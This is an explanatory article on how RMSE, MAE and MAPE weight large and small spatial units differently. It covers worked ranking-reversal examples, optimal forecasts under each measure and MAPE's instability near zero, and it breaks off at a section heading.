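# How RMSE, MAE and MAPE rank forecasters differently across places of different size

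## The three accuracy measures and two meanings of spatial size

Forecast accuracy measures reduce many errors to one number so that people can compare forecasters. The three most common are the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Traffic engineers, electricity grid operators, epidemiologists and demographers all use these measures and usually forecast for many places at once. Here, a place is any spatial unit that gets its own forecast, such as a road sensor, a grid cell, a county or a state.

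Some places can be thousands of times larger than others. RMSE, MAE and MAPE weight large and small places differently, so one forecaster can rank first on RMSE and another on MAPE for the same set of forecasts. A ranking reversal occurs when two forecasters change order only because the measure, or the way of averaging it, changes.

### From one forecast to a score

A point forecast is a single number predicted for an unknown quantity, for example 430 vehicles passing a sensor between eight and nine tomorrow morning. The error is the difference between that number and the true value. Authors differ on its sign. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) subtracts the forecast from the true value, while *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, subtracts the true value from the forecast, so a forecast that is too high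 has a positive error. The choice does not affect RMSE, MAE or MAPE, because RMSE squares the error and the other two use its absolute value.

To compare forecasters, people pick a penalty for a single error and average it over all the forecasts. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes this as

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the forecast in case $i$, $y_i$ is the true value and $S$ is the penalty. Squared error, absolute error and absolute percentage error are three choices of $S$.

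People's choice of measure depends a good deal on their field. Gneiting counted the papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volumes of several journals. Of the 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and two used absolute percentage error. Of the 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used squared error, ten absolute error and eight absolute percentage error, with some using more than one. In the three most recent company surveys he collected, from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. A meteorologist and a sales planner could well rank the same forecasts differently because they habitually use different measures.

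### The formulas and their units

Write $y_i$ for the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of forecasts. Then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(y_1-\hat{y}_1)^2+(y_2-\hat{y}_2)^2+\dots+(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2}{n}}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{y_i}$$

The formula for MAPE assumes that true values are positive.

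RMSE squares each error, so it is much more sensitive than MAE to a few large errors. *Error measures* gives an example with ten true values that alternate between 10 and 12 and a forecast of 11 every time. Every error has size 1, so MAE and RMSE are both 1. If one of the true values changes from 10 to 20, MAE rises to 1.8, while the mean squared error rises to 9 and RMSE to 3.

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the data, so converting a traffic dataset from vehicles per hour to vehicles per five minutes divides both by twelve without improving the forecasts. For the same reason, neither number means much unless the reader knows how large the forecast quantity is. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an MAE of 10 is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1000 and very bad for one that averages 1.

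MAPE has no units, so people use it to compare datasets, but the data need a meaningful zero. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, explains that a percentage error in a temperature makes no sense in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the zero on those scales is arbitrary. MAPE also divides by the true value, so it is undefined when that value is zero and can become very large when it is near zero, a problem covered in a separate section.

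*Error measures* rewrites MAPE as a weighted MAE in which each absolute error gets the weight $1/y_i$. An error of 5 vehicles therefore counts a hundred times as much on a road with 50 vehicles as on a road with 5,000.

MAPE divides each error by the true value, which has little effect on rankings when the true values are all about the same. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* compares three simple methods on Australian quarterly beer production. The best, which repeats the value from the same quarter a year earlier, has the lowest error on all three measures, with an RMSE of 14.3 megalitres, an MAE of 13.4 megalitres and a MAPE of 3.17%. The worst has 62.7, 57.4 and 14.18%. Dividing each method's MAE by its MAPE gives between 405 and 423 megalitres, so MAPE here is nearly MAE divided by a constant, and the two are unlikely to rank the methods differently. They are likely to disagree only when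 the true values differ widely in size, as they usually do when the data come from many places.

Two other measures appear later in the evidence. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the MAE divided by the MAE of a naive forecast, such as repeating the last value, on the series' own history.

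### Unit size and network size

A "larger" spatial dataset may have larger units or a larger network. Unit size is how large the forecast quantity typically is at one place, such as vehicles per hour at a sensor or residents in a county. Network size is the number of places in the dataset. A population dataset of the fifty US states has large units and a small network, while one of all the counties in those states covers the same people with smaller units and a far larger network.

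Road traffic research has mostly dealt with network size. *LargeST* (2023), a benchmark dataset of sensor readings from California highways, comes in four versions: 716 sensors in San Diego County, 2,352 in the Greater Bay Area, 3,834 in Greater Los Angeles, and 8,600 across the state, including those in the three regions. Researchers test their models on all four. *UltraSTF* (2025), for instance, forecasts the next twelve 15-minute intervals at every sensor and reports MAE, RMSE and MAPE. With a fifth of a year's data held back for testing, this produces roughly 60 million errors for San Diego and 720 million for California, and each measure reduces them to one number per dataset.

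Network size alone does not change RMSE, MAE or MAPE. If a dataset contained every place twice, with the same true values and forecasts, the sums and $n$ would both double and the scores would stay the same. A larger network changes the scores only when the added places differ from the existing ones in unit size or in how hard they are to forecast. They usually do differ, so network size and unit size are easy to confuse.

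Weather forecasters work with another kind of size, the physical area of a grid cell. On a grid with equal steps of latitude and longitude, cells shrink towards the poles, and a cell at 60 degrees has half the area of one at the equator. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), a test of an AI weather model, therefore weights each squared error in proportion to the cell's area, because equal weights would give high latitudes too much influence on the RMSE. Area is separate from unit size, since a cell with twice the area does not have twice the temperature, and a county with a small area can have a large population.

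### Pooled and per-place averages

Suppose there are $N$ places and place $i$ has $n_i$ observations. We can summarize accuracy across all places as one number in two ways. A pooled average combines the observations from all places and averages once. A per-place average computes the measure within each place and then takes the plain mean of the $N$ results.

For MAE the two are close relatives. The pooled MAE is

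$$\text{MAE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\text{MAE}_i, \qquad n=\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

so when every place has the same number of observations it equals the per-place average exactly, and the same goes for MAPE. They come apart when the counts are unequal, which happens when sensors fail, or when the scorer leaves out observations whose true value is zero or missing (masking). Take a city sensor with 900 usable readings and an MAE of 40, and a rural one with 100 readings and an MAE of 4. The pooled MAE is 36.4 and the per-place average is 22.

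RMSE is different, because the square root gets in the way. With equal counts,

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{RMSE}_i^2}$$

whereas the per-place average is just the mean of the $\text{RMSE}_i$. The pooled figure is never the smaller of the two. The square of the pooled figure exceeds the square of the per-place figure by exactly the variance of the $\text{RMSE}_i$ across places. The more uneven the errors are from place to place, then, the further pooling pushes the RMSE up.

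If a forecaster misses by 10% on both a motorway with 5,000 vehicles an hour and a rural road with 50, the errors are 500 and 5 vehicles an hour. The motorway then adds as much to the sum behind the MAE as 100 such rural roads, and as much to the sum behind the RMSE as 10,000, because the RMSE squares the errors. In the MAPE, the two roads count the same. Percentage errors in real data tend to be larger at small places, which makes large places dominate somewhat less, but not usually by enough to cancel a factor of 10,000.

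In the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, a Bayesian method had the lowest RMSE, and Zellner concluded in 1986 that it was the most accurate. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect on them (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992, *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*).

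Computing RMSE or MAE for each place and then averaging the results only partly fixes this. It removes the effect of unequal numbers of observations and, for RMSE, takes the square root before places are combined, so differences between places are no longer squared. But the errors are still measured in vehicles, so the motorway contributes 500 to the mean and the rural road contributes 5. Removing that difference in scale requires dividing by something that grows with the place, as MAPE does.

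Domination by large places is not always a fault. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasting the high-volume series more accurately can be a valid objective, since those may be the ones that matter. A grid operator who has to buy the electricity that a forecast missed pays by the megawatt-hour, wherever the miss occurred. But a score determined by a few big cities is of little use to a health officer in a small county. A pooled RMSE is misleading when someone reports it as if it showed which forecaster is better at most places.

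Published work freely mixes the two averages. *Knowledge-Graph-Augmented Chronos-2 for HEC-RAS Surrogate Forecasting* (2026), a paper on flood forecasting, computes one RMSE per flood event by pooling squared errors over all river cross sections, forecast windows and lead times, then averages the RMSEs of its two events with equal weight. The cross sections with the largest errors therefore dominate each event's RMSE, but neither event gets more weight for having more data.

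The same choice arises when averaging over time. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) points out that the RMSE in WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather models, averages over time inside the square root, while some other models' evaluations do not. Two papers can therefore report different RMSEs for the same forecasts.

A pooled RMSE always lies between the lowest and the highest RMSE among the places, because it is a kind of average of them. Some related scores lack this property. One is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which hydrologists often use to compare the squared errors with the spread of the observations around their own mean. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) showed in *The divide and measure nonconformity* that its value for a whole dataset can fall outside the range of its values for the parts. Unit size is again the cause, because combining a large river with a small one widens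 the spread of the observations, and the overall score can then be better than the score of either river alone.

### Three places, three winners

In a small example, three places have true values of 1000, 100 and 10. Forecasters P, Q and R each make one forecast per place, and the table gives the size of each error, with the percentage error in brackets.

| Place (true value) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
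| Large (1000) | 30 (3%) | 50 (5%) | 60 (6%) |
| Middle (100) | 30 (30%) | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Small (10) | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) | 0.5 (5%) |

For P, the RMSE is the square root of (900 + 900 + 9)/3, or 24.6. The MAE is (30 + 30 + 3)/3 = 21.0, and the MAPE is (3% + 30% + 30%)/3 = 21%. The same steps for Q and R give these scores, where lower is better:

| Measure | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
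| RMSE | 24.6 | 28.9 | 34.7 | P |
| MAE | 21.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 | Q |
| MAPE | 21% | 9% | 4.3% | R |

The large place determines the RMSE ranking. Q's squared error there is 2,500 of its 2,508 total across the three places, and R's is 3,600 of 3,604.25. P's is only 900. P misses by 30% at the middle place, where the others miss by 2%, but that adds only another 900, so P still has clearly the lowest RMSE.

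Q ranks ahead of P on MAE because of the middle place. Q's absolute error is 20 units larger than P's at the large place, but 28 units smaller at the middle one and 1 unit smaller at the small one. The large place again determines the order of Q and R. R's error is 10 units larger than Q's there and only 1.5 units smaller at the small place, even though R's forecast for the small place was four times as close.

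R has the lower MAPE because of the small place. Q and R tie at the middle place, Q's percentage error is one point lower at the large place, and R's is 15 points lower at the small one. That 15-point gap is a difference of 1.5 units, in a dataset whose true values add up to 1,110.

R would win on all three measures if the large place were missing, and P would win on all three if it were the only place. Each forecaster's skill at each place is the same whichever measure is used, and the measures differ only in how much weight they give the large place relative to the other two.

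The ranking can also reverse when only the averaging method changes. Each place here has one observation, so its RMSE is the size of its error, and the per-place average of RMSE equals the MAE, which is 21.0, 18.0 and 20.8 for the three forecasters. P ranks first on pooled RMSE but last on per-place RMSE.

Network size changes when the dataset gains places. For example, it could gain nine more small places, each with a true value of 10, where each forecaster makes the same error as at the original small place.

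| Measure | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 12 places | 12.5 | 14.6 | 17.3 | P |
| MAE, 12 places | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | R |
| MAPE, 12 places | 27.8% | 17.3% | 4.8% | R |

Every RMSE has fallen by about half and every MAE by about two thirds, though nobody forecasts any better. The new places are small and have small errors in units, which dilute the error at the large place. The MAPEs have gone up because all three forecasters have a higher percentage error at the small place than their average over the original three. The winner on MAE has changed from Q to R, because R beats Q by 1.5 units at each of the ten small places, which outweighs the 10 units R loses at the large one. P still wins on RMSE, and with errors like these it would take 141 small places for Q to overtake it.

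## Theory: the forecast each measure rewards

P, Q and R changed order in the three-place example because RMSE, MAE and MAPE weight large and small places differently. The measures can also disagree at a single place. A forecaster usually knows, at best, the probability distribution of tomorrow's traffic, and has to report one number from it. The number with the best expected score differs between measures, so two forecasters who agree on the distribution can report different numbers and each score better under a different measure.

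### The optimal point forecast

Write $Y$ for the unknown outcome, $f(y)$ for its probability density and $x$ for the forecast. The optimal point forecast under a penalty $S$ is the number with the lowest expected penalty:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}\,[S(x,Y)]$$

For squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(Y-x)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}\,Y - x)^2$$

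Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome's mean. The forecaster cannot change the variance but can bring the second part to zero by reporting the mean. RMSE has the same optimum, because taking a square root does not change which forecast has the lowest score.

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error by that amount if the outcome lies below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome lies above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, that is, until it reaches the median. How far above the forecast the outcomes lie doesn't matter.

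Absolute percentage error reduces to the same problem with a different density:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Y-x|}{Y}\right]=\int_0^\infty |y-x|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy = c\int_0^\infty |y-x|\,g(y)\,dy$$

$$g(y)=\frac{f(y)}{c\,y}, \qquad c=\int_0^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The constant $c$ makes $g$ a probability density. The last integral in the first line is the expected absolute error for an outcome with density $g$, so the optimal forecast is the median of $g$. Gneiting calls it the (−1)-median, because $g$ is proportional to $y^{-1}f(y)$. It is never above the ordinary median, because the factor $1/y$ shifts probability towards smaller values. If $c$ is infinite, the (−1)-median does not exist and the expected score keeps improving as the forecast approaches zero.

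Gneiting proved that if a penalty is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome, the optimal forecast becomes the same feature (mean, median and so on) of the distribution with density proportional to $w(y)f(y)$. His result also covers relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the outcome. The optimal forecast is then the median of the density proportional to $y f(y)$, which is at least as high as the ordinary median, whereas dividing by the outcome lowers the optimal forecast.

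When a measure averages over many places, each forecast affects only its own terms in the average, so the optimal forecast for a place is the same as if it were the only one. A motorway may dominate the pooled RMSE, but the best forecast for a rural road is still that road's mean. The weights on places matter when forecasters fall short of the optimum, as all real ones do. WAPE and MASE both divide absolute errors by amounts that are the same for every forecaster, so over a long test period the median is optimal for both.

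### Three forecasts from one distribution

One example is the gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, whose density is $f(y)=y\,e^{-y}$ for positive $y$. It is skewed to the right, with many small outcomes and a few large ones, as daily case counts often are. Its mean is 2. Its median $m$ solves $(1+m)e^{-m}=\tfrac12$, which gives $m\approx1.678$. Its (−1)-median is found by dividing the density by $y$, which leaves $e^{-y}$, an exponential distribution with median $\ln 2\approx0.693$.

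Suppose three forecasters all know this distribution, and each reports one of the three numbers every day. Their long-run scores follow from

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-x)^2 = 2+(2-x)^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}|Y-x| = x-2+(2x+4)e^{-x}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Y-x|}{Y}\right] = x-1+2e^{-x}$$

| Forecast reported | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | **1.414** | 1.083 | 127.1% |
| 1.678 (median) | 1.450 | **1.052** | 105.2% |
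| 0.693 ((−1)-median) | 1.926 | 1.386 | **69.3%** |

Each forecaster wins under one measure, although all three have the same information. The mean and the median differ by less than 3% on RMSE and MAE. The differences on MAPE are large, and the forecaster with the best MAPE is too low about 85% of the time. Over a year, its forecasts would add up to roughly a third of the true total. A fourth forecaster who reported zero every day would have a MAPE of exactly 100%, lower than that of the mean or the median.

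If the scale were 1,000 instead of 1, the three forecasts would be 2,000, 1,678 and 693, and the MAPEs would not change. The relative gap between the forecasts therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, and the size of a place matters only because large places tend to have less spread relative to their mean. A later section works this out for sums of gamma variables.

Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, gives a similar example with a log-normal distribution, where the optimal forecasts are about 4.5 for RMSE, 2.5 for MAE and 1 for MAPE. He describes the MAPE forecast as close to the mode, the most likely value. The two are equal for a log-normal distribution, but not for every distribution. The gamma distribution above has its mode at 1, well above its (−1)-median.

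Hardly anyone needs a (−1)-median for its own sake. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) notes that MAPE is common in influenza forecasting and calls its target "nonstandard and rather exotic". In a simulation by Gneiting, described in a later section, a forecaster with no information beats a well-informed one on MAPE.

### Consistent measures and elicitable targets

A scoring function (the penalty $S$) is consistent for a target, such as the mean, if the target minimizes the expected penalty under every probability distribution. It is strictly consistent if the target is always the only number that does. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, provided the expected penalties are finite. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) likens a strictly consistent measure to a "truth serum", because forecasters get their best expected score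 by reporting what they believe.

A target is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Means, medians and other quantiles are elicitable. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, is not, so no average of penalties can reliably identify who forecasts it best.

Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or name an elicitable target and score the forecast with a measure consistent for that target. Many people who request forecasts do neither. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, contrasts two long-running surveys of economists. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks what they "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician would read as a request for the mean, while the Livingston survey asks for their forecast. Papers on traffic forecasting commonly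 report MAE, RMSE and MAPE for a single set of forecasts, but one set can't be optimal for all three if the outcomes are skewed.

A target usually has infinitely many consistent measures. The ones for the mean are, under mild conditions, the Bregman functions

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where $\phi$ is any convex function. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\phi(y)=-\log y$ gives a measure called QLIKE, $y/x-\log(y/x)-1$, which depends only on the ratio of the true value to the forecast. A forecast that is 10% too high therefore costs 0.0044 on both the motorway and the rural road of the earlier example, while under squared error the motorway's miss counts 10,000 times as much.

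The median also has a consistent measure that depends only on the ratio, the absolute difference of logarithms $|\log x-\log y|$. When all values are positive, a comparison can therefore remove unit size and still score forecasts of the mean or the median. MAPE also removes unit size, but it changes the target of the forecast.

### When rankings survive a change of measure

If squared error and QLIKE are both consistent for the mean, one might hope that they rank forecasters alike. Patton shows that they do, given enough data, when three conditions hold:

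- One forecaster's information includes everything that the other's does.
- Neither forecast contains estimation error, the error from fitting a model's parameters to limited data.
- Both models are correctly specified, meaning that they can represent the true mean given the information they use.

Under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster wins under every measure that is consistent for the mean, and the same holds for the median. The result applies wherever there are repeated observations, and Patton mentions elections across states and sales across stores. In the ideal case, the weights given to places of different size would not matter, because the better-informed forecaster would be at least as good everywhere.

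If any one of the conditions fails, the ranking can reverse, and Patton constructs an example for each. In his example for the first condition, two forecasters predict the same outcome from different signals. One sees a modest signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other sees a crisis signal, which appears 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Both report the correct mean given what they see. The crisis forecaster ranks higher under measures that put more weight on errors at low values, and the other ranks higher under measures that put more weight on errors at high values.

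A second example compares a forecast that repeats the last value with the correct model, whose parameters are estimated from only 100 observations. Repeating the last value scores better on squared error, but the correct model scores better under consistent measures that penalize large values more heavily.

Patton found the same pattern in real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which beat a survey of consumers. The order changed under other measures that are also consistent for the mean but penalize errors more heavily in one direction than the other.

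The conditions rarely hold in practice. Every model that learns from data has estimation error, and competing traffic or epidemic models are simplifications that often use different inputs. Some targets are exceptions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) studies forecasts of shares that add up to one, and identifies a kind of average for which all consistent measures rank forecasters the same way when there are three or more categories.

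A Murphy diagram compares two forecasters under all consistent measures for the mean, or for a given quantile, at once. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proves that each of these measures is a weighted mixture of simple ones, each tied to a threshold. The diagram plots each forecaster's average score on the simple measures against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster wins under every one of these measures. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the measure.

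### How far apart RMSE and MAE can be

RMSE and MAE have different targets, but they are also tied together by arithmetic. The variance of any list of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Applying this to the absolute errors $|e_i|$ gives

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|)$$

a relation that *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* uses to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE so strongly. Since a variance cannot be negative, RMSE is never below MAE, and the two are equal only when all errors have the same size. There is also an upper limit. The sum of the squared errors is at most the square of the summed absolute errors, so

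$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\,\text{MAE}$$

For a given MAE, RMSE is highest when a single forecast accounts for all of the error. Four errors of size 2 give an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while three perfect forecasts and one error of 8 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 4.

Differences in size between places widen the gap between RMSE and MAE. With equal numbers of observations per place, the variance of the absolute errors is the average variance within places plus the variance of the places' MAEs. If every absolute error is 500 vehicles on the motorway and 5 on the rural road, the absolute errors don't vary within either place, but the pooled MAE is 252.5 and the pooled RMSE is 353.6. The difference in size between the two roads accounts for nearly half of the squared RMSE.

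The identity also implies that RMSE and MAE can rank two forecasters in opposite orders only if the one with the lower MAE has the more variable absolute errors. The two measures agree when both forecasters' errors have the same distribution apart from its scale, because the ratio of RMSE to MAE is then the same for both (about 1.25 for unbiased, normally distributed errors). They also agree when one forecaster's MAE is more than $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than the other's, where $n$ is the number of forecasts. With three forecasts that means 1.73 times smaller, but with the roughly 60 million errors in the San Diego traffic data it means about 7,700 times, so this guarantee is useless for large datasets.

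A reversal requires the forecaster with the lower MAE to have a higher variance of absolute errors, by more than its squared MAE is lower. In the three-place example, Q's squared MAE was 117 lower than P's (324 against 441), but the variance of its absolute errors was 350 higher (512 against 162). Reversals were common in *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark in which the model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest mean squared error in only 54.4% of cases.

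### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Environmental scientists have disputed for two decades whether RMSE or MAE is the better summary. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an "inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error" because it mixes the average size of the errors with how much their sizes vary and how many errors there are. They used sets of four errors like those above, where MAE stays at 2 while RMSE ranges from 2 to 4. A reader who sees only a rise in RMSE cannot tell whether the typical error grew or only a few errors did. In 2009 Willmott and two colleagues recommended that researchers use MAE instead.

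Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that the example shows only that the two measures differ, since one could also hold RMSE constant and let MAE vary. They prefer RMSE when errors are normally distributed, because it then estimates the standard deviation and so describes the whole distribution. They drew random normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With four errors per sample, RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 over five samples, and with 100 it ranged from 1.00 to 1.05. So although the upper limit of RMSE grows with the number of errors, RMSE itself varies less, and a larger network does not inflate it through size alone.

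Chai and Draxler's case for RMSE is weakest in its assumption that errors are normally distributed. They mention an earlier comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite measurements, in which RMSE was between 1.63 and 2.29 times MAE. Unbiased normal errors would have given a ratio of 1.25, so those errors included far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. They also suggest that it may be justifiable to discard outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors. In a dataset of many places, that could mean discarding the largest places. They do not claim that RMSE is better in general, and they recommend reporting several measures.

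Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that each side is right for a particular distribution of errors. If the errors are independent and all come from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the probability of the data under a model is

$$\log L = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

so the model with the lowest RMSE is the most likely one. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the sum contains $|e_i|$ instead of $e_i^2$, and the model with the lowest MAE is the most likely. He traces the question back to the eighteenth century. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared errors are optimal for normal errors, but allowed the astronomer Arthur Eddington to add a footnote saying that absolute errors often work better in practice, because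 real observations contain outliers.

This argument assumes that all errors come from the same distribution, so it does not carry over directly to a score pooled over places of different size. If errors are normal at each place but the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is larger at larger places, the sum becomes $\sum e_i^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$, and the likelihood is highest for the model with the lowest squared error after each error is divided by its place's standard deviation. Pooled RMSE leaves out that division. The pooled errors are also no longer normal. For example, if the variances $\sigma_i^2$ follow an exponential distribution across places, the pooled errors follow a Laplace distribution. Hodson notes that errors in river-flow models typically vary in size in this way, and that taking logarithms can help unless many of the flows are at or near zero.

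His criterion identifies the more likely model for a given error distribution. It does not address Gneiting's question of whether a user needs the mean or the median, which users of skewed forecasts have to settle first. A grid operator who adds up forecasts from many places needs means, whatever the error distribution, because the means for each place sum to the mean of the total, which is generally not true of medians.

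*Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on the best measure. A later paper, *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022), recommends using the ratio of RMSE to MAE as well. A ratio far above 1.25 is a sign that a few large errors, or a few large places, dominate the RMSE.

### Training loss

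Machine learning models adjust their parameters to minimize an average penalty on past data, called the training loss. A model trained on squared error therefore moves towards predicting the mean, and one trained on absolute error moves towards predicting the median. This gives a model an advantage on the measure that matches its training loss, even if it has learned no more from the data than its competitors.

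In the gamma example, a model that has learned the distribution perfectly would forecast 1.678 if trained on absolute error and 2 if trained on squared error. Training on squared error gives a 2.9% higher MAE, while training on absolute error gives a 2.6% higher RMSE. The model trained on absolute error also has a lower MAPE, 105.2% compared with 127.1%, because the median is closer to the (−1)-median than the mean is. It would therefore do better on two of the three measures, even though both models have learned the same distribution.

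Hewamalage and colleagues criticize machine learning papers that score every model on MAE when only the proposed model was trained on absolute error and all its competitors were trained on squared error. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of small forecasting models, describes the usual procedure for long-range forecasts as training on squared error and then reporting both squared and absolute error. This treats all models alike, but it scores forecasts of the mean on absolute error, which rewards forecasts of the median.

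Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, train the models in their benchmark on absolute error by default, leaving out abnormal values, because this typically gives better results than squared error or absolute error on all values. One well-known traffic model had an MAE of 28.15 in an earlier paper and 18.80 on the same dataset in their benchmark. They list data processing, training choices (including the loss), and the way researchers compute the measures among the sources of such differences.

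Matching the loss to the measure does not always give the best forecasts. Patton notes that with limited data, a loss with a slightly wrong target can still give better forecasts if it makes the parameters more stable. *RI-Loss* (2025) reports that absolute error was a better training loss than squared error for five models, and suggests that squared error makes models fit noise. In *HiMoE* (2024), replacing absolute error with a loss designed to even out accuracy across road sensors barely changed the MAE, RMSE or MAPE of most traffic models, but that test did not compare training for the mean with training for the median.

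*Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) found failures on industrial data that persisted whichever measure the researchers used for scoring. Models trained on squared error deteriorated most when many true values were zero, and models trained on absolute error deteriorated most when the data were strongly skewed. A mismatch between training loss and scoring measure can explain a difference of a few percent between two models, but some differences reflect how well each loss suits the data.

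## Theory: why MAPE is unstable when true values are near zero

MAPE divides each error by the true value, so an error of 5 vehicles counts as 0.5% when the true value is 1000, 500% when it is 1 and 5000% when it is 0.1. A true value of 0.1 can occur when the data are averages over several readings.

### One small value in the average

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts and misses by 5 each time. The true value is 1000 in 99 cases and 0.1 in the last one. MAE and RMSE are both 5, but the MAPE is (99 × 0.5% + 5000%)/100, or 50.5%. The last case accounts for 99% of that score, and without it the MAPE would be 0.5%.

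*Traffic Queue Length and Pressure Estimation for Road Networks* (Ehlers, 2019) compared a neural network with a conventional method for estimating the length of queues at traffic lights in a simulated road network. On one lane, the neural network had a lower MAE than the conventional method (15.0 metres against 67.1) but a higher MAPE (190.9% against 53.4%). Ehlers attributed the higher MAPE to the start of the run, when the true queue was close to zero and the neural network estimated around 20 metres.

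The neural network also estimated the number of vehicles on each lane. On another lane, its estimates were off by 1.9 vehicles on average, but the MAPE was 61,124,881.6%. Each true value was the average of ten whole-number counts, one per second, so the smallest possible positive value was 0.1. Missing that by a few vehicles gives an error of a few thousand percent. A MAPE in the tens of millions of percent can only come from true values that were zero or within rounding error of it. For all 120 lanes together, Ehlers reported only the MAE, because at least one lane always had an unusable MAPE.

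### When the expected MAPE is infinite

For many distributions, every positive forecast has an infinite expected MAPE. Let $f(y)$ be the density of a positive outcome $Y$, and suppose that $f(y)$ stays above some positive number $a$ for all $y$ between 0 and $\delta$. Any density that is continuous and positive at zero meets this condition. Take a forecast $x>0$ and let $b$ be the smaller of $\delta$ and $x/2$. If the outcome falls below $b$, the error is at least $x/2$, so

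$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Y-x|}{Y}\right]\;\ge\;\int_0^{b}\frac{x/2}{y}\,f(y)\,dy\;\ge\;\frac{a\,x}{2}\int_0^{b}\frac{dy}{y}\;=\;\infty$$

The last integral is infinite because the logarithm of $y$ goes to minus infinity as $y$ approaches zero. A smaller $a$ or $x$ makes no difference, since any positive multiple of infinity is still infinite.

A forecast of zero has a percentage error of $|Y-0|/Y = 1$ whatever the outcome, so its MAPE is exactly 100%. Negative forecasts have an infinite expected MAPE, by the same argument as positive ones. Zero is therefore the only forecast with a finite expected MAPE, which makes it optimal even though it uses no data.

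For example, the exponential distribution with mean 1 has density $e^{-y}$, which equals 1 at zero. Its optimal forecast is 1 for RMSE, $\ln 2\approx0.693$ for MAE and 0 for MAPE. The gamma distribution in the last section, with density $y\,e^{-y}$, has a nonzero optimal forecast for MAPE because its density falls to zero at zero.

The MAPE of a test set is finite as long as no true value is exactly zero, but it doesn't converge as the test set grows. For example, if outcomes are exponential with mean 1 and a forecaster always predicts 1, the MAPE is typically around 740% over a thousand outcomes and around 1,430% over a million, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a value very close to zero. Adding places can therefore raise the MAPE even if their true values have the same distribution as the old ones and the forecaster is no worse at predicting them. RMSE and MAE converge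 to finite values in this example.

### The advantage of low forecasts

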